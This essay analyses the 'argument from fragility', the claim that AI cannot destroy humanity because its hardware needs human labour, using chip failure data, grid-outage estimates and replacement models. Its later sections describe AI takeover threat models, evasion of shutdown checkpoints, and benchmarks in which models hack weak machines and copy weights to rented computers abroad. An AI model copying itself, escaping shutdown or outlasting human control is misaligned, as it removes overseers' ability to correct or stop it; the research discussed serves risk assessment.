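# Could fragile machines threaten humanity as a whole?

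## The argument from fragility, premise by premise

Some writers cite the argument from fragility as a reason to doubt that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Computers overheat, lose power and break, and people keep the electricity on and replace the broken parts. The argument is that an AI system that killed people on a vast scale would kill the electricians, miners, lorry drivers and chip engineers whose work keeps it running. It would break down before it had killed everyone, and the survivors would recover.

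A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with access can copy. The file does nothing until it is run on specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres with a heavy power supply, cooling equipment and maintenance staff. Many current systems are agents. A simple chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent chooses its next step, acts through software or machinery, processes the result and continues without a person approving each step.

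A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and it need not be malicious. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) explain that a mistake could matter so much because staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful steps towards almost any goal, including a badly specified one. But in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say that whether an AI tends to take these steps depends on the system and the constraints around it, and that a capable AI need not seek power.

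A machine here is a single physical device, such as a server or a pump. A system is the AI together with all the devices it runs on, which its operators can replace one by one. Much of the evidence for fragility is about machines, but the argument's conclusion is about systems, and this mismatch causes some of the argument's problems.

### The six premises

1. Unattended machines soon fail.
2. A dangerous system lasts no longer than its machines.
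3. Keeping the system going takes human labour.
4. Harm great enough to threaten humanity would take that labour away.
5. The harm stops when the system stops.
6. The system stops before humanity is beyond recovery.

Therefore humanity survives.

The six premises together imply that humanity survives. Suppose an AI system starts to do harm on a scale that threatens humanity. The harm removes the people whose labour keeps the system going (premises 3 and 4). Without them, the machines soon fail, and the system fails too (1 and 2). The harm then ends (5) while humanity can still recover (6). Rejecting a premise removes this reason to expect survival, but it does not show that humanity would die.

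Strictly, premises 5 and 6 would be enough by themselves. Premises 1 to 4 explain why the system would stop without anyone switching it off, but not when, since "soon" in premise 1 has no number attached. Premise 6 compares how long the machines run without people with how long the damage takes to become irreversible, so somebody could accept the first five premises and still reject the conclusion. Servers that ran for a year without staff and then died would be fragile machines, but a year might be long enough for the damage to become irreversible. Premise 5 is also less obvious than it looks, because some greenhouse gases that factories could make in bulk stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, according to an article in Scientific American.

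Small doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who gives each of the six premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together about a 53% chance (0.9 to the sixth power). Humanity might also survive for reasons unrelated to fragile machines, so 53% is only a minimum for the chance of survival. It is still far below the confidence some defenders of the argument express.

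### What counts as a threat to humanity as a whole

The question reached the general press in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at above 10%. The Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television. Sceptics mostly questioned the standing of the people making such estimates. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objected that the industry had set the terms of the debate and that journalists assumed the builders of a technology must know best. He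 cited the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about how the news coverage was constructing expertise. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, called any figure a wild guess and thought nuclear holocaust much more likely. None of this addresses how an AI system would keep its power on while it killed the people who supply it.

The published numbers are also hard to compare, because people mean different things by "doom". As Axios pointed out, some mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hubinger's figure was for everybody dying. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", which could be a much wider category.

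Sienicki and Sienicki draw distinctions between these outcomes that are worth adopting. Extinction is the death of every human being, so a disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not count. Collapse of civilisation is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, industry and institutions that keep global society going. It is irreversible only if survivors have permanently lost the means to make a viable future; they may be able to rebuild, even after centuries and with different institutions. Disempowerment means that people stay alive, perhaps numerous and well fed, but lose control over what happens to them, possibly for good. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power to shape its future. The term therefore includes irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, but not a collapse from which people recover.

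Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use "existential risk" for extinction alone, because the public argument is mostly about extinction. That describes the argument fairly, but the wider meaning is more useful here because the fragility of machines matters much more for some outcomes than for others.

The argument has some force against extinction. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a process able to wreck the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. Finding that mechanism gets harder if the machines are failing in the meantime. Because premise 6 mentions recovery, a generous reader could stretch the conclusion to cover irreversible collapse as well. But the argument doesn't rule out disempowerment. A population that is alive and working keeps supplying the labour,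 so premise 4 never applies, and nothing in the other five premises stops the system.

A formula from Sienicki and Sienicki shows where the gap lies. In simplified notation, they split the probability of an existential catastrophe into two parts:

P = p × (1 − Q) + r

Here p is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale disaster, Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after such a disaster, and r is the chance of a permanent outcome without one, for example through people gradually handing over decisions they can never take back. The six premises support a high Q, at least for extinction, but do not affect r.

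### Who makes the argument

The six premises are reconstructed from the work of writers who each defend part of the idea. The method follows Swoboda and colleagues, who restated three popular arguments against AI risk as numbered premises without attributing any whole argument to one person.

Blair Fix's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023), published on Economics from the Top Down, comes closest to stating the argument in full. Human bodies find food, digest it and repair themselves using abilities that evolved over billions of years and that hardly anyone consciously understands. Fix argues that machines lack these abilities, and that ChatGPT would last "a few seconds at best" if people stopped repairing its servers and cut their power. Fix concludes that unless AI has a body that can sustain and reproduce itself, the existential risk from it is "precisely zero".

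This covers premises 1 to 3, but the server example combines two different cases. Cutting the power stops a computer at once, but that is a person acting against it. Stopping repairs is the test of fragility, and a computer would take much longer than seconds to fail that way. Fix also concludes from "these machines cannot look after themselves" that the risk is zero, without addressing what a failing system could do before it failed. A commenter on the post gave an economic version of premise 4, arguing that if AI takes over all paid work, nobody will have the income to buy what it produces and the systems will fall out of use.

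In Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity*, Kyle Munkittrick responds to warnings that self-improving AI could escape human control. Munkittrick argues that these warnings assume technology can work without humans, and "It can't." An AI that launched every nuclear missile would destroy the infrastructure that powers it, and self-preservation ought to be a basic feature of any advanced AI. This argument contains premises 3 and 4. Much of the rest of the essay argues that software confined to a computer network can't act physically. Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, could attack only because the military had connected it to nuclear weapons and a fleet of robots. This objection is about access, so it would apply equally to machines that never broke.

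The most recent version of the argument is Adrien (2026), *L'IA dépendante de l'humanité pour sa survie ?* ("Does AI depend on humanity for its survival?"), published on 30 November by the news site Techno-Science. It likens AI on Earth to an astronaut in space. Humans evolved to live on this planet, but AI lives in industrial and computing infrastructure that people built, since neither processors nor a steady electricity supply occurs in nature. AI needs power stations, cooling, maintenance and component factories as an astronaut needs oxygen, water and a tolerable temperature. The comparison illustrates dependence well, but it suggests the wrong timescale. An astronaut without oxygen dies within minutes, and the analogy doesn't show how long a data centre would last without its suppliers.

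These writers treat premise 3, on human labour, as true for now, and several say so. Munkittrick would start to worry in an economy that was "solely robot labor". Adrien (2026), in *Une civilisation IA pourrait préférer quitter la Terre*, imagined an AI that had learned to run its own power, factories and repairs, and suggested that it might then settle on the Moon, away from the water and oxygen that corrode metal on Earth. *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, on the forum LessWrong, includes the claim that AIs exterminating humans would be committing mass suicide, and the reply that this is probably true today but will stop being true once machines can maintain themselves and the industries they depend on.

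The talk of suicide introduces a second argument that is easy to confuse with the six premises. Under the premises, the attack takes place and destroys the AI's own support, whatever its goal. Munkittrick's remark about self-preservation implies that the AI would foresee this damage and hold back. apxhard develops this deterrence argument at length in *Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. An AI listing everything it depends on would go from data centres to power and water, then to the factories that make fans and memory chips, then to their suppliers, down to a cobalt mine in Congo, and would never reach the end of the list. Replacing the whole chain with robots at once would mean betting its existence on a plan it could not test. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Blake Richards and colleagues, makes a similar point, that humans are to AI's existence what "oxygen-producing plants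 are to ours". Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, calls the murder of all humans suicide for the AI.

In the formula above, a deterrent lowers p and the mechanism raises Q. Deterrence fails if the AI miscalculates or has a goal that doesn't require it to survive. The mechanism doesn't depend on the AI being prudent, but it starts to work only after a great many people have died.

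### Three meanings of "self-limiting"

Self-limiting harm weakens or destroys its own cause, so it stops without anyone intervening. The argument describes two such processes. The first is wear, because the fans, drives and chips that an AI uses to do harm wear out as they run. The second is an attack that kills the people who run the power stations the AI needs. Wear happens even without an attack, and replacing the parts reverses it. The second process depends on premises 3 and 4, and it would not limit an AI that could do without human labour.

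People often add a third process, human intervention. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once answered a question about AI causing extinction with "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and added that they would turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk too, mainly from misuse.) Swoboda and colleagues call this reasoning the checkpoints argument. The argument is that people could stop a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than humans at nearly everything, at any of several points. Before it could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and then fail to shut it down.

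Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, because a superintelligence could earn money, persuade people, break into networks and copy itself to many places. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build one, though they note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

Human intervention is different from a machine limiting itself by wearing out. Intervention works only if people notice the danger, agree about it and act, and it would work just as well against a machine that never wore out. Fix treats the two as one by writing that the worst a rogue program can do is make "we pull its plug" necessary. They also conflict, because premise 4 supposes that the attack has already removed the people who keep the system running, including most of those who would know how to shut it down.

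## How quickly unattended machines fail

Premise 1 is that unattended machines soon fail. How soon depends on the machine. The chips that run AI models last for years on average, but the electricity grid that powers them might last about a day without staff.

### Failure rates and survival curves

A failure rate is the share of machines in service that break in a given period, usually a year. It counts only machines that were still working at the start of the period. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, compares it to a car's speedometer, because the reading can change from one moment to the next. The survival function S(t) is the chance that a machine still works at time t. If a steady 9% of the surviving machines fail each year, then

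S(t) = 0.91^t

with t in years. About 75% of the machines still work after three years, and half after about seven.

Machines seldom fail at a steady rate. NIST describes a "bathtub" curve, in which the failure rate starts high, drops within weeks or months, stays flat for most of a product's life and then climbs. IEEE's *Failure Rate* attributes the early failures to manufacturing and assembly faults, the random failures in the middle to outside stresses, and the late ones to fatigue, corrosion and other wear. Hard drives at the storage company Backblaze followed this pattern in 2013, according to *Effect of marital status on death rates. Part 2* (2015), which compares the mortality of people and machines. The drives failed at a rate of 5% a year for the first 18 months, 1.4% for the next 18 months and about 12% after that.

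Engineers often describe all three phases with the Weibull formula, S(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β), where S(t) is the share of machines still working at time t and η sets the timescale. The failure rate falls with age if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1. Suppose two fleets of chips each lose half their number in a little over seven years, one at a constant rate (β = 1) and the other through wear (β = 3). After three years, 75% of the constant-rate fleet and 95% of the wearing fleet still work. After fifteen years, the shares are 24% and 0.3%. Wear would therefore hardly slow an attack that lasted a year or two, but it would be a serious problem for an AI that had to survive for decades on old chips.

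Manufacturers often quote a mean time between failures instead of an annual failure rate. If 9% of the surviving chips fail each year, the mean is 10.6 years, but only 37% of the chips would last that long. An average measured in a young fleet can also be far too optimistic, because the chips haven't started to wear out. NIST separates failure rates for non-repairable parts from repair rates for repairable systems. Much of the published data on AI chips covers repairable systems and counts interruptions, many of which end with a restart.

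### How often AI chips break

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Meta trained its model Llama 3 405B on a cluster of up to 16,384 GPUs, a number that Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) confirms. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training, or about one every three hours. GPU problems caused 58.7% of them. At that rate, there would be about one GPU problem a year for every ten chips.

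Newer chips don't seem much more reliable. Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 2025. That is a rate of 22 failures a year per 100 chips, compared with 17 in Meta's run, counting failures from all causes. The sample is small, though, and some of the failures were slowdowns.

Few interruptions to a computing cluster are caused by a failed chip. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 128-GPU cluster built entirely from second-hand parts and run for a year. A reset or restart cleared 50 of its 58 incidents. The other eight needed new hardware: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. So under 1% of the GPUs failed in a year, although Nvidia had released that model in 2018 and data centres typically use such chips for about three years before selling them. The team had stress-tested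 the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones, so the failure rate was lower than it would be for a random batch.

The supercomputer Titan, in service from 2012 to 2019, provides a longer record. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) covers 19,319 of its older GPUs, of which 15,099, or 78%, had not failed when their records ended. More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan's roughly 19,000 slots, and many served for only part of the seven years, so the 78% is not a seven-year survival rate. The memory failures peaked once early and once late, which may mean they had two different causes.

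*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates in IBM's AI clusters, 2% to 5% a month, and many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. With no repairs, a fleet losing 2% a month would fall to half strength in just under three years. Even at 5% a month, that would take just over a year.

Machines that have only stalled still need a person or software to restart them. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois for 855 days. Each server was available 99.5% of the time, but several serious faults needed a manual reset or a reboot. During testing, one memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger a reset. Software can do much of this work. Meta's engineers had to make significant interventions only three times in 54 days.

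However, a restart doesn't repair a broken part. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) found that servers which repeatedly lose contact with their GPUs are unlikely to recover by themselves. But problems tend to be concentrated in a few machines. At Lablup, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of training. An unattended cluster might therefore lose its worst machines early and then decline more slowly than its average failure rate suggests.

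### How many chips a task needs at once

Suppose that 9% of chips die for good each year. This is a harsh assumption, since it treats nearly all of Meta's GPU problems as deaths. A single chip would still have an even chance of lasting seven years. If a task needs several chips at once and they fail independently, NIST's rule is to multiply their survival chances together. For n chips this gives

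S(t) = 0.91^(n × t)

and the average wait for the first failure is 10.6 years divided by n. For 16,384 chips, that is a little under six hours. The individual chips are as reliable as before, but the job now needs every one of them.

Real jobs stop more often than chip failures alone would suggest, because software faults and temporary errors interrupt them too. If 9% of chips died each year, a 1,024-GPU job would stop about every 90 hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job of that size at Meta.

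Training is especially fragile because the chips usually work in step, so one failure sends them all back to the last saved version. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimated that a cluster of that size would have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting took up to 10 of those minutes, which left 44% of the time for useful work. The team then changed the software so that only the group of chips containing the fault had to stop, which raised useful time to 80% on the same hardware.

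Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. They mainly need enough memory to hold the model's weights. Each of Lablup's servers has eight B200 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,536 gigabytes. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, one copy would need 2,000 gigabytes, which would take two servers, or 16 chips. At half a byte, it would fit on one server with eight chips. AI companies often keep the size of their best models secret, so 8 to 16 chips is only a rough estimate for a large current model. Less efficient software or chips with less memory would raise the number. *Context is Key* (2024) reports that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 needed more than 24 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the paper's test.

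If 9% of chips fail each year, a copy running on 16 chips would last about eight months on average before losing one, and a copy on 8 chips about 16 months. Salpekar and colleagues found a similar rate on a Meta cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, where they counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or one per server every 14 months. That count includes interruptions from software bugs and maintenance.

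The figures most often used to show that AI hardware is fragile come from training runs. They indicate how hard it would be for an unattended AI to train a successor on a huge cluster. An AI that only had to keep existing copies running would have a much easier task, especially if it could regroup the surviving chips.

### Power, cooling and networks

All these chips had staff nearby and a working electricity supply. Even so, the Illinois machine had eight system-wide outages in 855 days. Cui and colleagues traced none of them to a GPU error. Network faults caused three, file-system errors two and maintenance two, and a tornado caused the other by disturbing the power supply.

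Without people, the grid would probably fail first. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the rest. *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails* estimates how long each kind of plant in the United States and Canada would run if its staff vanished within hours. Una wrote it for the Straight Dope, a popular question-and-answer column, drawing on months spent in power-plant control rooms.

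| Supply | Una's estimate without staff | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours for many plants | Critical alarms every one to three hours, and coal bunkers that need refilling |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days in most regions | Falling pressure in the pipelines |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | An event that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure, since the water can last for months |
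| The grid as a whole | Most areas dark within 24 hours | Plants and lines dropping out one after another |

These are one engineer's estimates, partly based on conversations with colleagues, and nobody has tested them. They also date from when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Coal's share is now much smaller, so the order of failures could be different. But the blackout of August 2003 makes a fast collapse believable. More than 265 power plants went down within a few hours, even though they were staffed. Operators isolated a section of western New York that still had power and later used it to restart the rest.

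A nuclear plant can remain safe for some time without supplying the electricity a data centre needs. The AP1000, a reactor design reviewed by the US nuclear regulator (NRC), has passive cooling that can maintain a safe shutdown for 72 hours without operators or its normal power supplies, but the reactor generates no electricity during that time. After 72 hours, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, other equipment may have to replenish the cooling system or take over from it.

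The sudden disappearance of all staff is also an extreme case. With some warning, Una thought, the remaining operators could cut off districts, ignore minor alarms and keep nuclear plants running for perhaps a year or more before they needed new fuel. Coal plants typically had 45 to 60 days of coal on site and could make it last six months by running at lower power. China Daily (2020) reported early in the Covid-19 pandemic that the French company EDF was prepared to run its 58 reactors with a quarter of its staff absent for 12 weeks, or 40% absent for two to three weeks. If an attack killed people gradually, the power might therefore stay on for months.

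Data centres typically have batteries that carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the tanks on site usually hold enough fuel for a day or a few days. After that, someone has to deliver more. *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, a worst-case scenario from the British Cabinet Office, includes disruption to fuel, water, mobile and internet services, all of which a data centre may need. A typical data centre might run for a few days after the local grid failed, which is much longer than the "few seconds" Blair Fix allowed ChatGPT but a tiny part of the working life of its chips.

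Cooling would stop along with the power. Tightly packed AI servers can overheat within minutes if the cooling fails while they are still running, and the chips then slow down or switch off to prevent damage. But long exposure to heat shortens the chips' lives. *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025) reports that earlier research linked GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer to how well heat escaped from the room. *SSH-Net* (2026) shows that GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets survived less well than those at the bottom.

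Network equipment is fairly durable while it has power. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that each month at the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches failed, and 0.051% of those switches had a critical error or crashed. Both rates come to less than 1% a year.

Solar power is the main exception to a quick loss of electricity. Panels need no fuel and have few moving parts, and manufacturers commonly guarantee them for about 25 years. The inverters that convert their output for ordinary use tend to fail sooner, often after 10 to 15 years, and batteries wear out too. National Geographic described how a small local grid with solar panels, wind turbines, storage and automatic controls could keep supplying power with little human involvement. Most existing solar arrays would need some rewiring first, because they switch off when the main grid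 fails so that they don't electrocute repair crews.

### Solar storms and other common causes

Multiplying survival chances works only if parts fail independently. In a common-cause failure, many machines fail together for one reason. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand for heating and hit power plants and supporting equipment that lacked protection against freezing. The state could not generate enough power and had to disconnect customers (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). Software can also cause such failures. Salpekar and colleagues traced a growing number of drive failures at Meta to a single firmware bug that stopped the drives from saving data.

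A severe solar storm could black out several countries at once. The Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat transformers or trigger protective equipment that shuts lines down. In March 1989 a storm blacked out Quebec in about 90 seconds, and most customers were without power for around nine hours. A storm as strong as the one in 1859, which set some telegraph offices on fire, might also destroy large transformers, and replacements can take years to arrive.

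Solar storms add only a little support to premise 1. The dangerous currents build up in conductors many kilometres long, so chips inside a building and solar panels wired directly to them would probably survive. Storms on the scale of 1859 seem to happen at most about once a century, which puts the chance of one during a year-long attack at around 1%. A storm would also cut power to the survivors' hospitals and water pumps, as well as to the AI's data centres.

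### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

The pseudonymous AI risk writer Noosphere89 and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed online about how long an AI could last without people. Noosphere89 argued that chips, solar cells and robots depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Noosphere89 considered power the most urgent problem, predicting that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would have no electricity after two weeks at most.

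Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which every human dies at once, leaving an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann running on a single chip. A solar panel powers the chip, and the AI controls two robots remotely. The robots can build and repair other robots from scavenged parts, and whenever they salvage another chip and solar cell, the AI starts another copy of itself. Byrnes asked what exactly would break in "weeks or months". Solar cells can work for 30 years, GPUs reportedly last for decades, and the AI would take great care of chips it could not yet replace.

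Noosphere89 had not realised that the solar panel was independent of the grid. Given that assumption, Noosphere89 agreed that the AI could rebuild its supply chains, though slowly and painfully, and that a misaligned AI would then be an existential threat. Byrnes conceded that the AI would need a long time before it could run a chip industry, and that connecting a chip to a solar panel takes some work. But he thought a skilled electrical engineer could make the connection with car batteries and other common parts, so his imagined AI could too.

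The concession depends heavily on the AI fitting on one chip. Noosphere89 expected the first AI capable of transforming the economy to need more computing power than Byrnes did, and today's large models probably need 8 to 16 chips per copy. A server with eight B200 chips draws up to about 14 kilowatts. Solar panels produce perhaps a fifth of their rated power on average because of nights and bad weather, so running the server at full power around the clock would take about 70 kilowatts of panels. Those panels would cover roughly ten house roofs, and the server would also need as much battery capacity as several electric cars. Two robots could perhaps collect all this if they kept working long enough.

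Cao and colleagues showed that scavenged chips can be useful by running a 70-billion-parameter model on 16 second-hand GPUs, which would have cost $960 in total at March 2026 prices. But people had chosen, tested and connected the parts and written special software, and the model was far less capable than the AI Byrnes imagined.

Byrnes's AI also has its own power supply from the start. An AI in an ordinary data centre would have to build one in the few days before its diesel ran out, unless it had prepared one before the attack.

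## Whether a system lasts longer than its parts

A system can keep working after all its original machines have failed, provided new machines take over in time. For example, a bacterium may divide within half an hour under good conditions, yet bacteria have lived on Earth for more than three billion years. This makes premise 2, that a dangerous system lasts no longer than its machines, ambiguous. It is true if it means that no system can outlast its last working machine. But the argument from fragility depends on the stronger claim that the system will fail at about the same time as its current machines, which follows only if nothing replaces them.

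### Failure and replacement

Mathematicians use a model called a birth-death process to work out when replacement is fast enough. Suppose each working machine fails at a rate of d a year and gives rise to new machines at a rate of b a year. Let q be the chance that a population starting from one machine eventually dies out. The next event is either a failure or an addition. A failure, with probability d/(b + d), ends the population. An addition, with probability b/(b + d), leaves two machines, and the population then dies out only if the descendants of both do, which has probability q². Therefore

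q = d/(b + d) + b/(b + d) × q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is the right answer. So the chance of dying out is d/b if b is larger than d, and otherwise it is 1. If a population starts with N machines and their lines are independent, all N lines have to die out, and for b larger than d the chance is

(d/b)^N

| Average life of a machine | New machines a year per working machine | Starting number | Chance of eventually dying out |
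|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 10 | 39% |
| 1 year | 1.1 | 100 | 0.007% |
| 50 years | 0.01 | 100 | 100% |

The fifty-year machines are much sturdier, but they fail at a rate of 0.02 a year, twice as fast as new ones arrive, so they are certain to die out. Whether a population survives depends on the ratio of these two rates and on how many machines there are at the start, not on how long a single machine lasts.

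The machines' lifetime does affect how long a population takes to die out, which matters for premise 6. A population of 100 fifty-year machines would have an even chance of still existing after about 430 years. With no replacement, the last of 100 one-year machines would fail after about five years on average. The model also allows unlimited growth, which is unrealistic. If there were room for only 100 machines, even one-year machines with fast replacement would eventually die out, after about 17,000 years on average.

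Today's data centres get new servers from factories that people run, rather than reproducing like bacteria, so operators could restock an empty building as easily as a full one. If the deliveries stopped, b would be zero and the fleet could only shrink, but it would still outlast its typical server. At the harsh 9% failure rate used above, an eight-chip server with steady power would lose its first chip after 16 months on average, while the last of 1,000 such servers to lose a chip would do so after about ten years. Wear would shorten the fleet's life, and regrouping the surviving chips would lengthen it.

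### When one event hits every machine

The 0.007% in the table assumes that the 100 machines fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of an event that destroys all of them. The chance of losing the whole population is then about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. Starting with a million machines instead of 100 would not lower these figures.

Spreading the machines out helps if it removes the shared cause of failure. Two groups with separate power supplies, each facing an independent 1% risk of destruction a year, would both be destroyed in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average. But data centres on different continents may still share a cause of failure, such as a bug in software they all run.

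Many common failures, such as power cuts, stop machines without destroying them. Most chips would work again if the electricity came back, but someone or something would have to restore it.

A common cause can also reduce the replacement rate, b. If the factories that make advanced chips closed, b would fall for every AI system that relied on them, however widely its machines were scattered. Premises 3 and 4 describe such an event, since the attack kills the people who make and install the replacements. Premise 2 is therefore a fair description only of systems that get their new machines from human labour, which means it depends mostly on premise 3.

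### Majority votes

Replacing whole machines is only one way to outlast their faults. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he published in 1956, showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts. The simplest method is to give the same task to three identical circuits and accept the answer that at least two of them agree on. If each circuit is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two circuits err or when all three do:

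3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% if the part counting the votes never makes a mistake. If that part errs 1% of the time, the error rate is 3.7%, and if it errs 8% of the time, the benefit disappears. Von Neumann found that once the voting parts err more than about one time in six, repeating the vote at stage after stage makes the output no better than chance.

He also described a stronger method, which replaces every wire with a bundle of wires and counts the signal as a "yes" only if nearly all the wires in the bundle carry it. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes and parts that err in 0.5% of operations, he calculated that each bundle would need about 14,000 wires for the computer to run eight hours between errors. With 17,500 wires per bundle, it would be about 1,600 times more reliable than that. He thought this was impractical with the technology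 of the time, but the calculation shows how quickly reliability can rise once a system has enough spare parts.

All of this also depends on the errors being independent. If three circuits always fail together, their majority vote is wrong as often as a single circuit. Even a small share of common failures matters when the circuits are reliable. Three circuits that each fail one time in 1,000 would produce a wrong majority about once in 330,000 tries if they failed independently, but about once in 10,000 if a tenth of those failures had a shared cause.

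Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) applied the three-way vote to real computers, where each voting module could be anything from a single adder to a complete machine. Without repairs, voting can eventually make a system less reliable than a single part. If three chips each fail at 9% a year and the system needs two of them to agree, it has a 98% chance of still working after one year, compared with 91% for a single chip. After ten years its chance is 34%, compared with 39% for the single chip, because the system fails once two chips have failed. Voting works well between repairs, but over a long period without repairs, a system that needed only one of its three chips would do better.

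### Stored weights and running systems

Data are much easier to preserve than working machines. Error-correcting codes store a little extra information that a computer can use to recover missing data. For example, someone could store the numbers 7 and 5 on two drives and their sum, 12, on a third. If any one drive fails, its number can be worked out from the other two. Practical codes do something similar with long strings of binary digits, and a computer can use a short digital fingerprint to confirm that a copy of a file is exact.

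The 2,000-gigabyte model discussed above would fit on one large hard drive. Suppose three people in different cities each keep a copy on a drive with a 5% chance of failing in a year. The chance that all three drives fail in the same year is about one in 8,000, and as long as one survives, its owner can make new copies. Gács (1986) observed that in computers made of unreliable parts, information stored during a computation decays and the system must actively maintain it. Archived data also decays, over years or decades, so the drives must eventually be replaced.

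Nobody can recall model weights once a developer has released them for download. The developer can delete its own copy and ask websites to remove theirs, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that developers can't patch weaknesses in such models after release, because they no longer host them. Users can also cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

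But stored weights pose no danger until someone runs them, which takes chips and electricity. While stored, they can't protect or replace the drives that hold them, and making more copies doesn't keep any data centre running.

If every running copy of an AI stopped, people could restart it years later from a surviving file in the archive, as long as they had suitable computers. The birth-death model doesn't allow for this, because a population that reaches zero stays there. Bacteria have no equivalent to the archive on that scale, although some survive long periods as dormant spores.

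### Models that copy themselves to other computers

An AI agent could also copy its own weights to another computer and run them there without a person doing it. Researchers have tested parts of this ability since 2023, and the results have changed quickly.

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided self-copying into 86 tasks, which covered acquiring resources, copying weights, installing on new computers and continuing to run there. None of the five models tested posed a credible threat, but they passed many of the tasks. AISI used 11 of the benchmark's evaluations to track progress. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and staying in place, and AISI thought success in real conditions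 was unlikely. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, also found significant obstacles to persistent self-copying, including models losing track of earlier information.

Part of the difficulty is getting into the other computer. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models were given access to the target machine in advance, and one openly available model copied itself in 70% of attempts. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models had to break in themselves. Excluding runs in which the model refused, the success rate rose from 6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Claude models copied the weights of a smaller, openly available model because they had no access to their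 own. An open model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33% of attempts. In one run, it produced a chain of three copies on rented machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours.

The targets were deliberately weak, with one easy flaw each and no active defences. They also needed suitable chips, which few computers on the internet have, and about 119 gigabytes of storage for the largest model. Air and colleagues thought finding enough vulnerable computers with these chips would be the main obstacle in practice.

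Under the birth-death model, a low success rate might still be enough if that obstacle disappeared. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and the researchers cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder. In ten days, a copy could make 240 hour-long attempts. At a 6% success rate, that would produce about 14 new copies for each one that defenders found and deleted. With few suitable targets, the number might be well below one, in which case the population would die out.

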